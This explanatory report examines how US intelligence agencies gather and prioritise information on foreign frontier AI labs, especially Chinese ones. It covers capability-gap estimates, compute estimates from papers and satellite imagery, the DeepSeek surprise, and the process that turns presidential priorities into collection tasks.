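# Directing US Intelligence Agencies to Report on Foreign Frontier AI

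## What US intelligence agencies are asked to find out about foreign AI labs

The White House has told US intelligence agencies to collect and report information on advanced AI built abroad, above all in China. An official might ask how far behind the leading Chinese lab is and which chips it uses to train its models. These questions concern frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability any developer has reached. A foreign frontier AI lab is an organisation outside the United States that builds such models.

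Public estimates of how Chinese AI models compare with American ones vary with the test. In spring 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body outside the intelligence agencies that tests AI models, placed a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek about eight months behind the American frontier. The tests DeepSeek chose implied a gap of only two months (CAISI, 2026). In July the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI in a ranking of front-end coding, or building the parts of a website that visitors see, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI published a joint test of Kimi K3's ability to exploit 41 known flaws in a component of the Chrome browser. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that it never managed to run code of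 its choosing on the target, while the strongest American models did so 20 times on average. An official who wants the gap expressed in months therefore has to specify which skill matters.

The number also goes out of date quickly. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China relayed an American developer's finding about the newest model from Zhipu, a Chinese company also known as Z.AI. The model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which its American maker had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committees concluded that nobody should still assume Chinese models are "safely six months behind" in cybersecurity. Yet the gap on that comparison was about five months, within the range of four to seven that the UK institute had earlier estimated for open models, as The Decoder's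 *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* noted, so it had hardly closed. The committees' worry makes more sense as one about danger, because Zhipu's model is open-weight, so anyone can download it, run it and remove its safeguards.

It is hard to single out one leading Chinese lab. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes a changing group of dozens of strong Chinese developers, so an agency that spends a year learning about one company may find that officials now want to know about another. CAISI's eight-month figure is based on a comparison of models that US and Chinese labs have already released. Outside testers cannot measure a model that a lab has finished but not released, which is one reason to ask intelligence agencies.

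It is harder to establish which chips a lab used to train its models. *White House* (Stan, 2026) quotes a July 2026 post by Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, about Moonshot's use of Nvidia's GB300 chips, which US rules bar from sale to Chinese firms. Kratsios wrote that Moonshot had acquired servers with these chips and had used such chips in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". The word "likely" matters because proof that a lab has access to chips does not show whether it used them to train a new model or to serve customers with an old one. In November Bloomberg reported on documents in which Moonshot agreed to rent 32 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips inside China. Moonshot disputes the documents, according to *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026).

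### Decisions that depend on the answer

Export controls are the most direct case. If Moonshot trains on chips rented in Thailand, the US government can restrict their use through rules on overseas data centres. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences where foreign data centres would give Chinese companies large amounts of computing power from advanced US chips. If the servers are in China, the government has to find out who shipped them there.

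Officials then need to know whether the rule works. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites people familiar with Moonshot's plans, who say the company expects the interval between its major releases to stretch from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Z.AI's next large model is already late, partly because American labs have become better at blocking distillation, the practice of training a model on answers from a more capable one. That delay began before the chip rule took effect. Officials could overrate or underrate export controls if they can't separate the rule's effect from that of blocked distillation. Separating them takes information from inside the companies, which so far the public has only from unnamed sources.

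Defence against AI-enabled cyberattacks depends more on the first half of the question. When an American lab builds a model that can break into ordinary company networks, banks and hospitals need to repair their systems before an equally capable open-weight model appears. Whether that model appears in four months or ten changes what a regulator should demand of them. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) quotes an April 2026 warning from the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, that AI able to cripple governments and businesses was close: "The timeline is not years, it is months." In late September and early October, attackers breached several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that a Chinese-built hacking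 tool running on a DeepSeek model played a part.

US negotiators also need intelligence on foreign AI labs. Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) argued in July 2025 that the United States and China might have to agree on shared guardrails against AI systems that escape human control. An American delegation would want to know how close Chinese labs are to building such systems and how to tell whether they kept a promise. It would also want solid evidence for any accusation it made. The dispute over how Moonshot built Kimi K3 has itself put cooperation between the two governments at risk, Yu (2026) reported in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk*.

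### Who does the work

The US intelligence community consists of 18 government organisations, which officials call elements, that collect or analyse intelligence. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), which recruits human sources abroad, is not part of any cabinet department. Nine elements belong to the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department. The most relevant of these to this report is the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications. Other elements belong to departments such as Justice, Energy, Treasury and State.

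The Director of National Intelligence (DNI) heads the intelligence community and sets its priorities, supported by the Office of the DNI (ODNI). Jay Clayton, the DNI, also took over the White House's AI portfolio in October 2026, according to *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026). He therefore oversees the agencies that report on foreign AI and helps make the policy their reports should inform. In Washington, a "principal" is someone with the authority to give an agency orders: the president, a cabinet secretary, the head of an agency or a top White House aide.

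SCSP's think-tank chapter *Intelligence in an Age of Data-Driven Competition* gives the usual reason for having agencies that historically watched armies and governments spy on companies' technical work. It argues that against a rival that nearly matches the United States in technology and wealth, knowing about new technologies and the organisations that field them matters as much as knowing about ministries and general staffs.

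### From a question to a report

Textbooks describe intelligence work as a cycle. For example, a Commerce Department official drafting a chip rule might want to know whether Moonshot trained Kimi K3 in Thailand.

The official's office passes the question to the intelligence community, where staff turn it into a requirement, a question specific enough for someone to answer. For example, they might replace "What is Moonshot doing in Thailand?" with "Which data centres rented GB300 servers to Moonshot or its intermediaries between January and June, and what did Moonshot run on them?" Managers then decide how much effort the requirement deserves, weighing it against existing questions about missiles and wars that need the same linguists, satellites and case officers.

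The next step is tasking, which means instructing a particular organisation to collect or analyse something. The NSA might look for messages between the lab and the operator of a data centre. The CIA might approach an engineer who worked there. Specialists in open-source intelligence, which draws on public or commercially available information, might read company filings, job advertisements and shipping records. The people, units and systems that gather information are called collectors. They produce raw intelligence, such as an intercepted email in Chinese, one person's account of a conversation, or a bill of lading.

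Translators and technicians make the material readable, and analysts then assess it. They check whether two reports come from different sources or the same one. They also need enough technical knowledge to see that a large order of servers could have more than one explanation. They produce finished intelligence, an analysis for a policymaker that states a judgement and how confident the analysts are in it. If the judgement is "probably", the policymaker may ask what evidence would settle the matter, and the cycle starts again.

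In practice, the process is less orderly. Analysts go back to collectors halfway through a draft, and collectors can happen to intercept the answer to a question before anyone has asked it. But people have to carry out every step, and AI develops so quickly that they have little time. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, so a report that takes eight months will describe the company's previous model.

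### Three jobs that share the word "AI"

Intelligence agencies report on what foreign AI labs can do, help protect American labs from foreign spying and copying, and use AI themselves to sift documents or find weaknesses in software. Press accounts often fail to distinguish these three jobs. President Trump included all three in a single order in June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026).

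Protecting American labs is the job most easily mistaken for reporting on foreign ones. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) publicly named six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, Z.AI and Alibaba, over the industrial-scale distillation of American models since late 2024. Officials had to know a good deal about Chinese labs to write this warning, but its purpose was to help American companies see who was copying them. Knowing that a company copies models tells officials little about how good its own engineers are or where it keeps its chips.

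The agencies' own adoption of AI tends to get the most attention. Government Executive's (2026) account of the June memorandum stressed closer ties with AI companies, faster access to their models and protecting them from theft. A reader could easily assume that the intelligence agencies' work on AI also included reporting on Chinese labs.

Work on one of these jobs can help with another. A model that reads Chinese well can speed up an analyst's work, and an attempted theft from an American lab reveals something about what the thief lacks. But the jobs also require the same few people. Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* lists what the White House assigned the NSA in June: helping build a secret test of models' hacking ability, deciding which models count as especially capable, and partnering with companies to keep their technology safe. The NSA's AI Security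 Center was also lending experts to a study of how to run commercial models on the most secret networks. An engineer who understands how a frontier lab trains its models would be useful for any of this work, and equally useful for judging whether Moonshot's account of Kimi K3 makes sense, but cannot do all of it at once. The president also set a 120-day deadline for the partnerships and for faster purchasing of AI, but none for reporting on foreign AI.

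### Why a clear order may not be enough

A clear White House order may not produce intelligence reports. Even if the president declares that foreign AI matters and every agency head agrees, the agencies may not write the requirement, reassign linguists or hire analysts who can read a Chinese lab's technical papers. In Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, Dean Ball, who drafted the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, called its instruction to monitor Chinese labs "one of the very hardest ones" to carry out.

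Several obstacles make it hard to get US intelligence agencies to report on foreign AI. The DNI has weak authority over most of the agencies he nominally leads. Those agencies compete over which of them is responsible for the subject. Within each agency, foreign AI competes with older missions and with the other two AI jobs. The law limits what agencies may collect and with whom they may share it. The senior officials who gave the order seldom have the time or staff to check whether it was carried out.

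Outsiders have difficulty judging how much each obstacle matters because the most useful evidence is secret. The president's list of intelligence priorities and the DNI's ranking of them are classified. The government publishes yearly totals for intelligence spending but does not divide them by subject, so outsiders cannot tell how much goes to foreign AI. Most finished reports are also secret. Under the June memorandum, a classified annex was due within 90 days, but the public text does not indicate whether the annex deals with foreign labs. Congress sees more than the public does. The House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee received classified briefings for their November report and attached a classified annex to it.

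The remaining evidence varies in strength. A published order shows what a president asked for but is weak evidence of what followed. A named official may know a great deal but may also have a policy to defend. Kratsios's sentence about Thailand could be based on intercepted messages, an industry tip or newspaper reports, and its wording doesn't show which. Unnamed sources may be right, but readers cannot check their claims. Former officials speak more freely, but often about matters they were not closely involved in. Ball told Statecraft that he had "only barely" worked with the intelligence agencies.

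The lack of public information is weak evidence of whether the agencies have carried out such orders. The public would probably have heard nothing whether analysts had given the president an excellent study of Moonshot's chips in August or had never begun one. The argument that such orders stall therefore has to rest mostly on how the law divides authority among the agencies and how they have handled similar orders before.

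## What can be learned about a foreign AI lab, and the DeepSeek case

Much of what an agency would want to know about a Chinese AI lab is public. Labs publish papers and models, satellites photograph data centres, and engineers list their employers online. This material leaves out more on some questions than on others. Secret collection is slow and expensive, so it makes sense to save it for those gaps.

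| Question | Public evidence | What usually stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| How much computing power does the lab have? | Trade data, chip sales, satellite images, power use | Smuggled chips; who uses which servers, and for what |
| How good are its released models? | Direct testing | Little, if the weights are open |
| How does it build them, and with which people? | Technical papers, authors' careers, job moves | Training data, failed experiments, methods left out of papers |
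| What has it built but not released, and what does it plan? | Hints in papers and interviews, leaks | Most of the answer |

A lab can mislead outsiders more easily on some of these questions than on others. If it exaggerates an open-weight model's test score, anyone can download the model and rerun the test, but outsiders cannot rerun the lab's failed experiments or inspect its accounts.

A lab's papers reveal a good deal about its staff. Amy Zegart, a political scientist at Stanford, described her study of DeepSeek, the Hangzhou company, on a Hoover Institution (2025) podcast. DeepSeek had credited 223 people on its five papers. Zegart's research assistant built AI tools to search the internet for their careers and found detailed records for 201 of them. More than half had never trained outside China, and most of the 49 who had spent time in the United States had stayed only a year. These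 findings could help an official judge whether tighter American visa rules would slow DeepSeek down.

Cruder indicators can miss such a company. *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025), by the threat-intelligence firm Recorded Future, ranks Chinese institutions by the number of papers they had placed since 2021 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Tsinghua University came first with 643. A company with five papers in total would hardly register in that count, however good the papers were.

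### Estimating the computing power behind a model

DeepSeek's papers also contain figures on computing power. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) includes enough of them for an outsider to check one against another.

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. V3 has 671 billion of them but uses only 37 billion to process each token, which is a word or part of a word. During training, each token costs about six arithmetic operations for every parameter in use. Two of these, a multiplication and an addition, go into the model's prediction, and the other four go into working out how to correct the parameters. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the main stage of training took roughly

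6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

The company reported 2.664 million GPU-hours for this stage, a GPU-hour being one AI chip running for an hour. The chips were H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. At 3,600 seconds to the hour, that makes about 9.6 billion chip-seconds, so each chip must have averaged

3.3 × 10²⁴ ÷ 9.6 × 10⁹ ≈ 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, or 340 trillion.

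Nvidia rates the H800 at nearly 1,000 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers and nearly 2,000 trillion with 8-bit numbers. V3's training mixed the two, so the average speed is between a sixth and a third of the peak. That is plausible, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data. If DeepSeek had reported a tenth as many hours, the chips would have had to run faster than physically possible, and outsiders would have known something was wrong.

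The calculation shows only that DeepSeek's figures are consistent with one another. Anyone can count the parameters in the downloaded model, but DeepSeek is outsiders' only source for the number of training tokens and GPU hours.

The same report gives the $5.576 million figure that later alarmed investors. To calculate it, DeepSeek added the hours for two shorter stages of training and assumed a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. DeepSeek said the figure covered only the official training of V3 and excluded earlier research and experiments. The company also wrote that the final run went smoothly and never had to return to an earlier version, but outsiders cannot tell from this how many earlier attempts failed. V3 also learned some of its reasoning from a model in DeepSeek's R1 series, and the total leaves out the cost of building that model.

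The figure also doesn't show how many chips DeepSeek owned. The company trained V3 on a cluster of 2,048 H800s in under two months. A company with 10,000 of them could in principle have done the same work in 12 days and used the chips for other work the rest of the year. In June 2025 a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had tried to get restricted chips through shell companies in Southeast Asia. NDTV's *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls*, which carried the story, added that the company had H100s acquired after the US ban. Even if all of this is right, the V3 figures could still be accurate, because they describe one training run and the official was talking about the company's whole stock of chips.

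### Testing released models

A released model's abilities are much easier to assess. When CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, it committed in advance to nine benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, so that it could not pick the ones that made the model look bad. They covered hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Two were not public, which made it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model on their answers.

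To combine the results, CAISI adapted a method from school testing called item response theory. Each model has an unknown capability θ and each task an unknown difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI then chose the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results. On the resulting scale, where 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten, DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. GPT-5.5's odds of success on a given task were therefore about 14 times DeepSeek's. To express the gap in months, CAISI looked for an older American model of similar ability and found GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

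The gap depended heavily on the benchmark. On one mathematics contest, DeepSeek V4 scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On PortBench, a non-public test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, they scored 44% and 78%. A test can't show much difference between two models when both get nearly full marks. This is a reason for caution about estimates that express the whole gap as a percentage. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. By October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, reported a gap of about 3%. An average like this can shrink because easy tests have stopped distinguishing between models, even if the stronger model is still far better at hard work.

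CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found a smaller lag for the next leading Chinese model. It matched GLM-5.2, released in June, with an American model from December 2025, a gap of about six months. In hacking, GLM-5.2 matched an American model from February, a gap of about four months. Z.ai had placed its model's coding between that of two versions of Anthropic's Claude, but on PortBench it did significantly worse than a Claude model older than both. Two models from different companies are too few to establish that the lag is shrinking.

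The testers tried to test the model fairly. They downloaded GLM-5.2, ran it on their own servers, and reproduced some of Z.ai's published scores to check that they had set it up properly. For the mathematics tests, they used a prompt supplied by Z.ai, because scores were 5 to 10% lower without it, and that difference could have been mistaken for a weakness in the model.

Kimi K3 was harder to test. Moonshot had not yet released the weights when UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American institutes, published their results in July, and the way the model was hosted limited them to a few hacking tests. They therefore based their overall hacking score on a single benchmark, with a wide margin of error. They also had the model attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in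 one of ten attempts, which may matter more than the average for a company with poor defences.

Politics can affect how officials present such results. When CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models in 2025, NIST, its parent agency, quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". CAISI publishes its scores and methods, so readers can judge the results without relying on Lutnick's summary.

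### Counting chips from above

Data centres give off heat, and the equipment that removes it usually sits on the roof. Ben Cottier and Lynette Bye of the research group Epoch AI used this equipment to estimate the computing power of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia (*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, 2026). They bought commercial satellite images, identified the type, size and number of cooling units, and calculated how much heat these could remove. They excluded one zone because it had too few cooling towers for modern AI servers. The other four finished buildings could supply about 286 megawatts to computers.

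Three of the four appeared to be running. One image showed what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower, and another showed coloured "ghosts" left by the fans, a sign that they were turning. To estimate the number of chips from the power figure, the researchers used estimates of Huawei's sales over time and assumed that chips went into service four months after sale. They concluded that the site was running about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of an older type. Each 910C does about three quarters of the work of an Nvidia H100, so the total was equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000.

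That interval is wide, but the main conclusion survives it. The central estimate was about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, and even the top of the range would be only about an eighth. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* page, updated on 27 November, put the American site at 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, which would lower Horinger's share to between 5 and 6%. The group's estimate for the whole company points the same way. Huawei will produce roughly 25 times less total computing power than Nvidia, according to Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*

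The capacity of a single site is easier to measure than that of a whole country. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) found that published estimates of China's total data-centre capacity differed by a factor of 15. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi work for SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells research on chips and data centres. They counted more than 1,000 facilities in China, with a total capacity of over 24 gigawatts, compared with 56 gigawatts in the United States. These totals include data centres not used for AI.

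Satellite images also cannot show who is using the servers. Cottier and Bye think Horinger probably has many different users. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how Chinese companies use computing power unless data centres have to report who their customers are. A spy or an intercepted contract could also reveal a customer, so that claim goes a little too far, but outside researchers do not have easy access to either.

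### The DeepSeek surprise

DeepSeek startled Washington in January 2025, although much of the evidence about it was already public. According to The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, Chinese media had profiled the company since 2023, the year it was founded, describing its pursuit of human-level AI and its large new office. Hangzhou, its home city, was offering AI developers up to 250 million yuan (about $34 million) a year towards computing costs. SemiAnalysis had published several pieces on the company's abilities.

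DeepSeek's ownership would also have given analysts some reason to expect that it could do a lot with limited hardware. Its owner, the hedge fund High-Flyer, has admitted to high-frequency trading, in which firms compete to react to news fractions of a second before their rivals. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* explains that such firms spend heavily on unorthodox ways to make data centres faster.

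In 2024 DeepSeek published V2, a model that already used two of the techniques that later made V3 efficient. Around the same time, OpenAI was preparing its first reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before answering. Katrina Mulligan, who handles OpenAI's relations with national security agencies, later said that before the release her team told senior officials, including some at the National Security Council, that the company believed it was four to six months ahead of its competitors (The Washington Times, 2025).

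By the autumn some Pentagon employees were reportedly using DeepSeek's chatbot. On 9 December Ben Buchanan, President Biden's special adviser on AI, spoke at CSIS, a Washington think tank, about why the government found AI hard to follow. In the transcript, *International AI Policy* (2024), he says that the Defense Department paid for earlier breakthroughs such as radar and the early internet, so officials understood them better than many in government now understand frontier AI, which private companies built.

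DeepSeek released V3 later that month, along with the technical report containing the $5.576 million figure. The report mentioned the R1 series, so a careful reader could tell that the company already had a reasoning model. On 20 January 2025, the day President Trump took office, DeepSeek released R1 and said it matched OpenAI's reasoning model.

Investors reacted a week later, on 27 January, when Nvidia's shares fell 18% and the company lost $589 billion in market value (Mok, *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*). The next day the White House announced that the National Security Council was reviewing the app's implications (Shalal, Shepardson and Singh, *Trump’s crypto tsar says IP theft possible in DeepSeek’s shock rise*). Meyer (2025) wrote in *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek* that the administration appeared as surprised as the markets.

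Accounts differ on who else was surprised. Zegart said that DeepSeek surprised investors and the CIA, but none of the AI faculty she met at Stanford, who had followed it for a couple of years. Her host, the China scholar Elizabeth Economy, recalled that people from American AI companies had been tracking it too. But Mulligan called it a "jarring moment" for OpenAI and its competitors. These accounts may be compatible. OpenAI had expected someone to catch up in four to six months, and DeepSeek did so in about five, but Mulligan's team had assumed that another American lab would be first.

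### Whether the agencies failed to collect or failed to pay attention

If the agencies failed to collect the important facts, those facts must have been secret, and the remedy would be more spies and intercepts. The agencies may instead have failed to pay attention to facts that were available but that nobody with influence took seriously.

The shock came mostly from how close DeepSeek's models were to the best American ones and from the company's claim that training V3 had been cheap. DeepSeek had published V3's performance and stated training cost in a report in December. Investors had money at stake and could read the report for free, but they took about a month to react. This suggests that inattention was a bigger problem than lack of information, and that it was not limited to the government.

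Better intelligence would still have helped with some things. An engineer inside the company might have revealed in the autumn how well R1 was doing, giving Washington weeks more warning. Secret sources might also have established how many chips DeepSeek had, which nobody could learn from its papers. Officials were still working on this in June 2025, when The Japan Times (2025) reported a growing conviction in Washington that DeepSeek's capabilities may have been exaggerated and had relied heavily on American technology. Anyone could test the capabilities because the weights were public, but it was harder to establish how much the company had depended on American chips.

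DeepSeek was harder to pick out in advance than it seems in hindsight. Chinese regulators had registered 302 generative AI services by January 2025, according to Recorded Future, and an analyst who started from that list could have spent months on companies that never became important. Noticing DeepSeek early would have required people who could read the V2 paper and see that it was unusual, as the Stanford faculty could because they worked in the field.

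What the agencies knew is still not public. The Cipher Brief's opinion piece infers that they gave no adequate warning, because senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. Zegart did not explain how she knew that the CIA was surprised. A policymaker's surprise is good evidence of what reached the policymaker, but weaker evidence of what analysts had written. Someone may have sent a sound paper on DeepSeek to an official who was about to leave office, or to a successor who had not yet started. That would also have been a failure of attention, but more analysts would not have fixed it.

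### The warning of June 2026

A year and a half later, the agencies had apparently underestimated foreign AI again. On 22 June 2026, the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies warned that AI would transform hacking within months. That week, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* column, drawing on conversations with officials, reported that China and Japan had "gotten closer, faster than intelligence agencies anticipated".

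The warning itself supports less than this. NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) mentions no foreign country or lab. It tells company boards to install security updates faster and replace outdated systems, and its signatories run cyber defence agencies. CyberScoop reported that the alliance expected advanced hacking abilities to become widely available within the year. Axios, citing unnamed officials, connected the warning to Chinese and Japanese progress.

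If those officials were right, the agencies had a forecast by 2026, and it was too low. But nobody has published the forecast, so outsiders can't tell whether it was wrong by two months or by a year, or which measure of progress it used. The Japanese example, Sakana AI's product, switches between models that other companies have made available, including American ones, and the company claims it reaches the level of Anthropic's Mythos. Its success would show that a clever combination of existing models can be powerful. But this doesn't involve a Japanese lab training a frontier model of its own, so an agency that watched for large training runs in Japan would have missed it.

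Intelligence agencies apparently expected too little of Chinese labs, but analysts without access to secrets have not forecast much better. In spring 2025, RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that China would probably match American models within the year, though it argued that America's larger stock of chips mattered more. This overestimated Chinese labs. The following April, the best Chinese model CAISI had tested was still eight months behind by CAISI's measure.

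### What open sources miss

The DeepSeek case is the best argument for relying on open sources. Professors, bloggers and a few firms understood the company before officials who could call on the intelligence agencies did. The same has happened with other subjects. *Congress to the intel community* (Merchant, 2023) describes a congressional review that found the agencies' secret sources had given officials little useful information as COVID-19 spread in China. Open-source work is also cheap, and officials can share the results with allies and companies without exposing a spy.

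But DeepSeek was unusually easy to study because it published its methods and weights. Other important Chinese companies are less open. Everlyn and his co-authors point out that the biggest customer of China's data centres files no annual report with US regulators, and that several of the largest owners have never listed on a stock exchange. A lab can also stop publishing, which would leave CAISI with no weights to download.

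Some labs may already be holding models back. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, told Axios that the Chinese quite possibly have very good models that they keep private. He offered no evidence, and open sources could hardly provide any. Even DeepSeek keeps much private. In 2026 someone leaked a transcript of remarks by its founder, Liang Wenfeng, about the company's computing infrastructure and Huawei's AI systems. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* found the leak important because Liang was so specific. Analysts could compare his claims with papers and supply-chain data, but they couldn't have learned the claims from those sources.

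Secret collection can also show that a threat is smaller than people fear. Recorded Future compares the AI race to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American leaders wrongly believed the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles. By 1961, reliable secret satellite pictures had given them better numbers. President Johnson later said the country had built things it did not need because of needless fears.

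To answer most questions about released models, an agency needs people who can read technical papers and run tests far more than it needs spies. It needs spies and intercepts to find out what a lab is training now, on whose chips, and when it plans to release the result. The spies also need direction from the technical readers. A case officer who has an hour with a DeepSeek engineer will learn little by asking what V3 cost to train. The officer would learn more by asking how many runs failed first and what the company's other chips were doing, but it takes someone who has read V3's technical report closely to think of those questions.

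## How a president's priority becomes a collection task

Before a CIA case officer can ask a DeepSeek engineer about failed training runs, someone has to decide that the agency should spend time on DeepSeek rather than, for example, on a Russian missile designer. That decision starts with a list of priorities the president approves and passes through several offices before it reaches anyone who collects information.

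### The president's list and the DNI's ranking

The President's Intelligence Priorities are the topics on which the president most wants intelligence. *National Security Memorandum/NSM-12*, which President Biden signed in 2022, sets the rules for choosing them. The deputies committee of the National Security Council (NSC), made up of the second-ranking officials of the main departments, must meet at least every two years to update the list. If the deputies disagree, the cabinet-level principals committee takes over, and if the principals disagree, the president decides. This procedure probably makes it easier to add topics than to remove them, because a deputy who tries to remove another department's topic risks a dispute that goes all the way to the president.

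NSM-12 requires a review only every two years. At its usual pace, Moonshot would release four major models in that time. Previously, ODNI's *ICD 204* (2007) required the principals to review the topics twice a year. Officials can still meet more often than NSM-12 requires.

The president's list is too general to direct anyone's work, so the DNI's staff turn it into a ranking, the National Intelligence Priorities Framework (NIPF). President Bush ordered its creation in February 2003. That April, NSA's *NIPF--What Is It and What Does It MEAN for Intelligence Community Priorities?* (2003) described a matrix that links each issue to particular countries or organisations. One row might cover advanced computing and one column China, with their priority as a number where the two meet. In a 2013 version that Edward Snowden leaked, priorities ran from 1 (highest) to 5. The Federation of American Scientists'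 *A New Policy on Setting Intelligence Priorities* calls the framework "perhaps the single most important administrative tool" for managing US intelligence.

The other members of the Five Eyes alliance receive a version of the matrix. It isn't public, so outsiders don't know whether foreign frontier AI has its own row or shares one with subjects such as quantum computing.

Intelligence Community Directive 204, ODNI's *National Intelligence Priorities Framework*, assigns responsibility for setting intelligence priorities. John Ratcliffe, then DNI and now CIA director, signed the current version in January 2021. The president and the national security adviser choose the top tier of priorities. For each topic, a senior official called an Intelligence Topic Expert weighs competing proposals from agencies and policymakers and recommends a rank. Only the DNI may change a rank, whether on orders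 from the president or the national security adviser, after a routine review, or in response to a sudden development. The DNI's deputy director for mission integration manages the process.

NSM-12 also lets the DNI respond to an emerging threat or crisis by raising any item to Priority 1 for up to 180 days at a time, after consulting the national security adviser. The wording appears to allow renewals. The release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 might have justified using this power. A temporary increase in priority works best for questions that agencies can answer with sources they already have. The CIA is unlikely to find, vet and recruit an engineer at a Chinese lab within 180 days, and even if it did, the engineer would only start to be useful as the higher priority expired.

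Both documents are probably still in force. ODNI's own list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, includes ICD 204. The Federation of American Scientists' list records changes to other directives as late as March 2025 but shows no version of ICD 204 after January 2021. ICD 204 still cites a Bush-era order that Biden revoked in NSM-12, but this matters little because NSM-12 also requires ODNI to run the framework.

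The status of NSM-12 is less certain. Presidential memorandums normally stay in force until a president revokes them, and President Trump does not appear to have publicly revoked this one. His June 2026 memorandum on AI, NSPM-11, replaced Biden's NSM-25 but did not change NSM-12. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), easily confused with Biden's NSM-12, deals with cybersecurity and rescinded two other directives. Trump could have replaced NSM-12 in a classified order. If he hasn't, officials should have reviewed the president's list by 2024 and again by 2026.

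### One question, from request to answer

Suppose a Commerce Department official drafting chip rules asks in January which chips a Chinese lab is using to train its next model, which the lab plans to release in June. The lab, the dates and the events below are invented, but the steps follow ICD 204 and the usual division of labour among the agencies.

The official first needs a ranked topic that covers the question. Commerce has no agency in the intelligence community, but NSM-12 gives departments that need intelligence a role in setting priorities. Biden addressed it to the commerce secretary, among others. Suppose the matrix has an entry for advanced computing in China at Priority 2. The question would rank below everything at Priority 1, such as signs that China is preparing to attack Taiwan, and equally with everything else at Priority 2. If no entry fits, the official has to persuade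 a topic expert to recommend a new one, and could be told to wait for the next review.

Next, an intelligence officer writes the question up as a requirement and attaches the code for the matching entry in the matrix. "Which chips trained this lab's next model?" is a poor instruction for a collector, because no single email or photograph is likely to contain the answer. The officer therefore splits it into what servers the lab has bought or rented since last summer, where they are, and what is running on them. The first part is much the easiest to collect on, so a busy officer may send only that one forward. By February the requirement is to find out what restricted chips the lab has. An agency could answer this completely without finding out what the lab trained its model on. Kratsios's statement about Moonshot's chips in Thailand left the same gap.

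The requirement then goes to collection managers, who decide which people and machines might get the answer. Each kind of collection has a functional manager, such as the NSA director for intercepted communications and the CIA director for human sources. Under ICD 204, these managers are supposed to turn the national ranking into requirements for their own field. The same question might rank high at the NSA, because it already monitors a company that rents servers to the lab, and low at the CIA, because it knows nobody at the lab. Managers also consider the cost, the chance of success and the danger of exposing a source. Choosing an easy Priority 3 question over a hopeless Priority 1 is often sensible, but it means the official's question can be passed over for a lower-ranked one.

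In March the NSA tasks a team. The team needs a linguist who knows both Chinese and the vocabulary of data centres, and few people do. Then a war breaks out somewhere else, as when the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026. Chinese linguists can't translate Persian, so they probably stay where they are. But the engineers who get into foreign networks and the managers who approve their operations can move to the war, so the linguists end up with less to translate.

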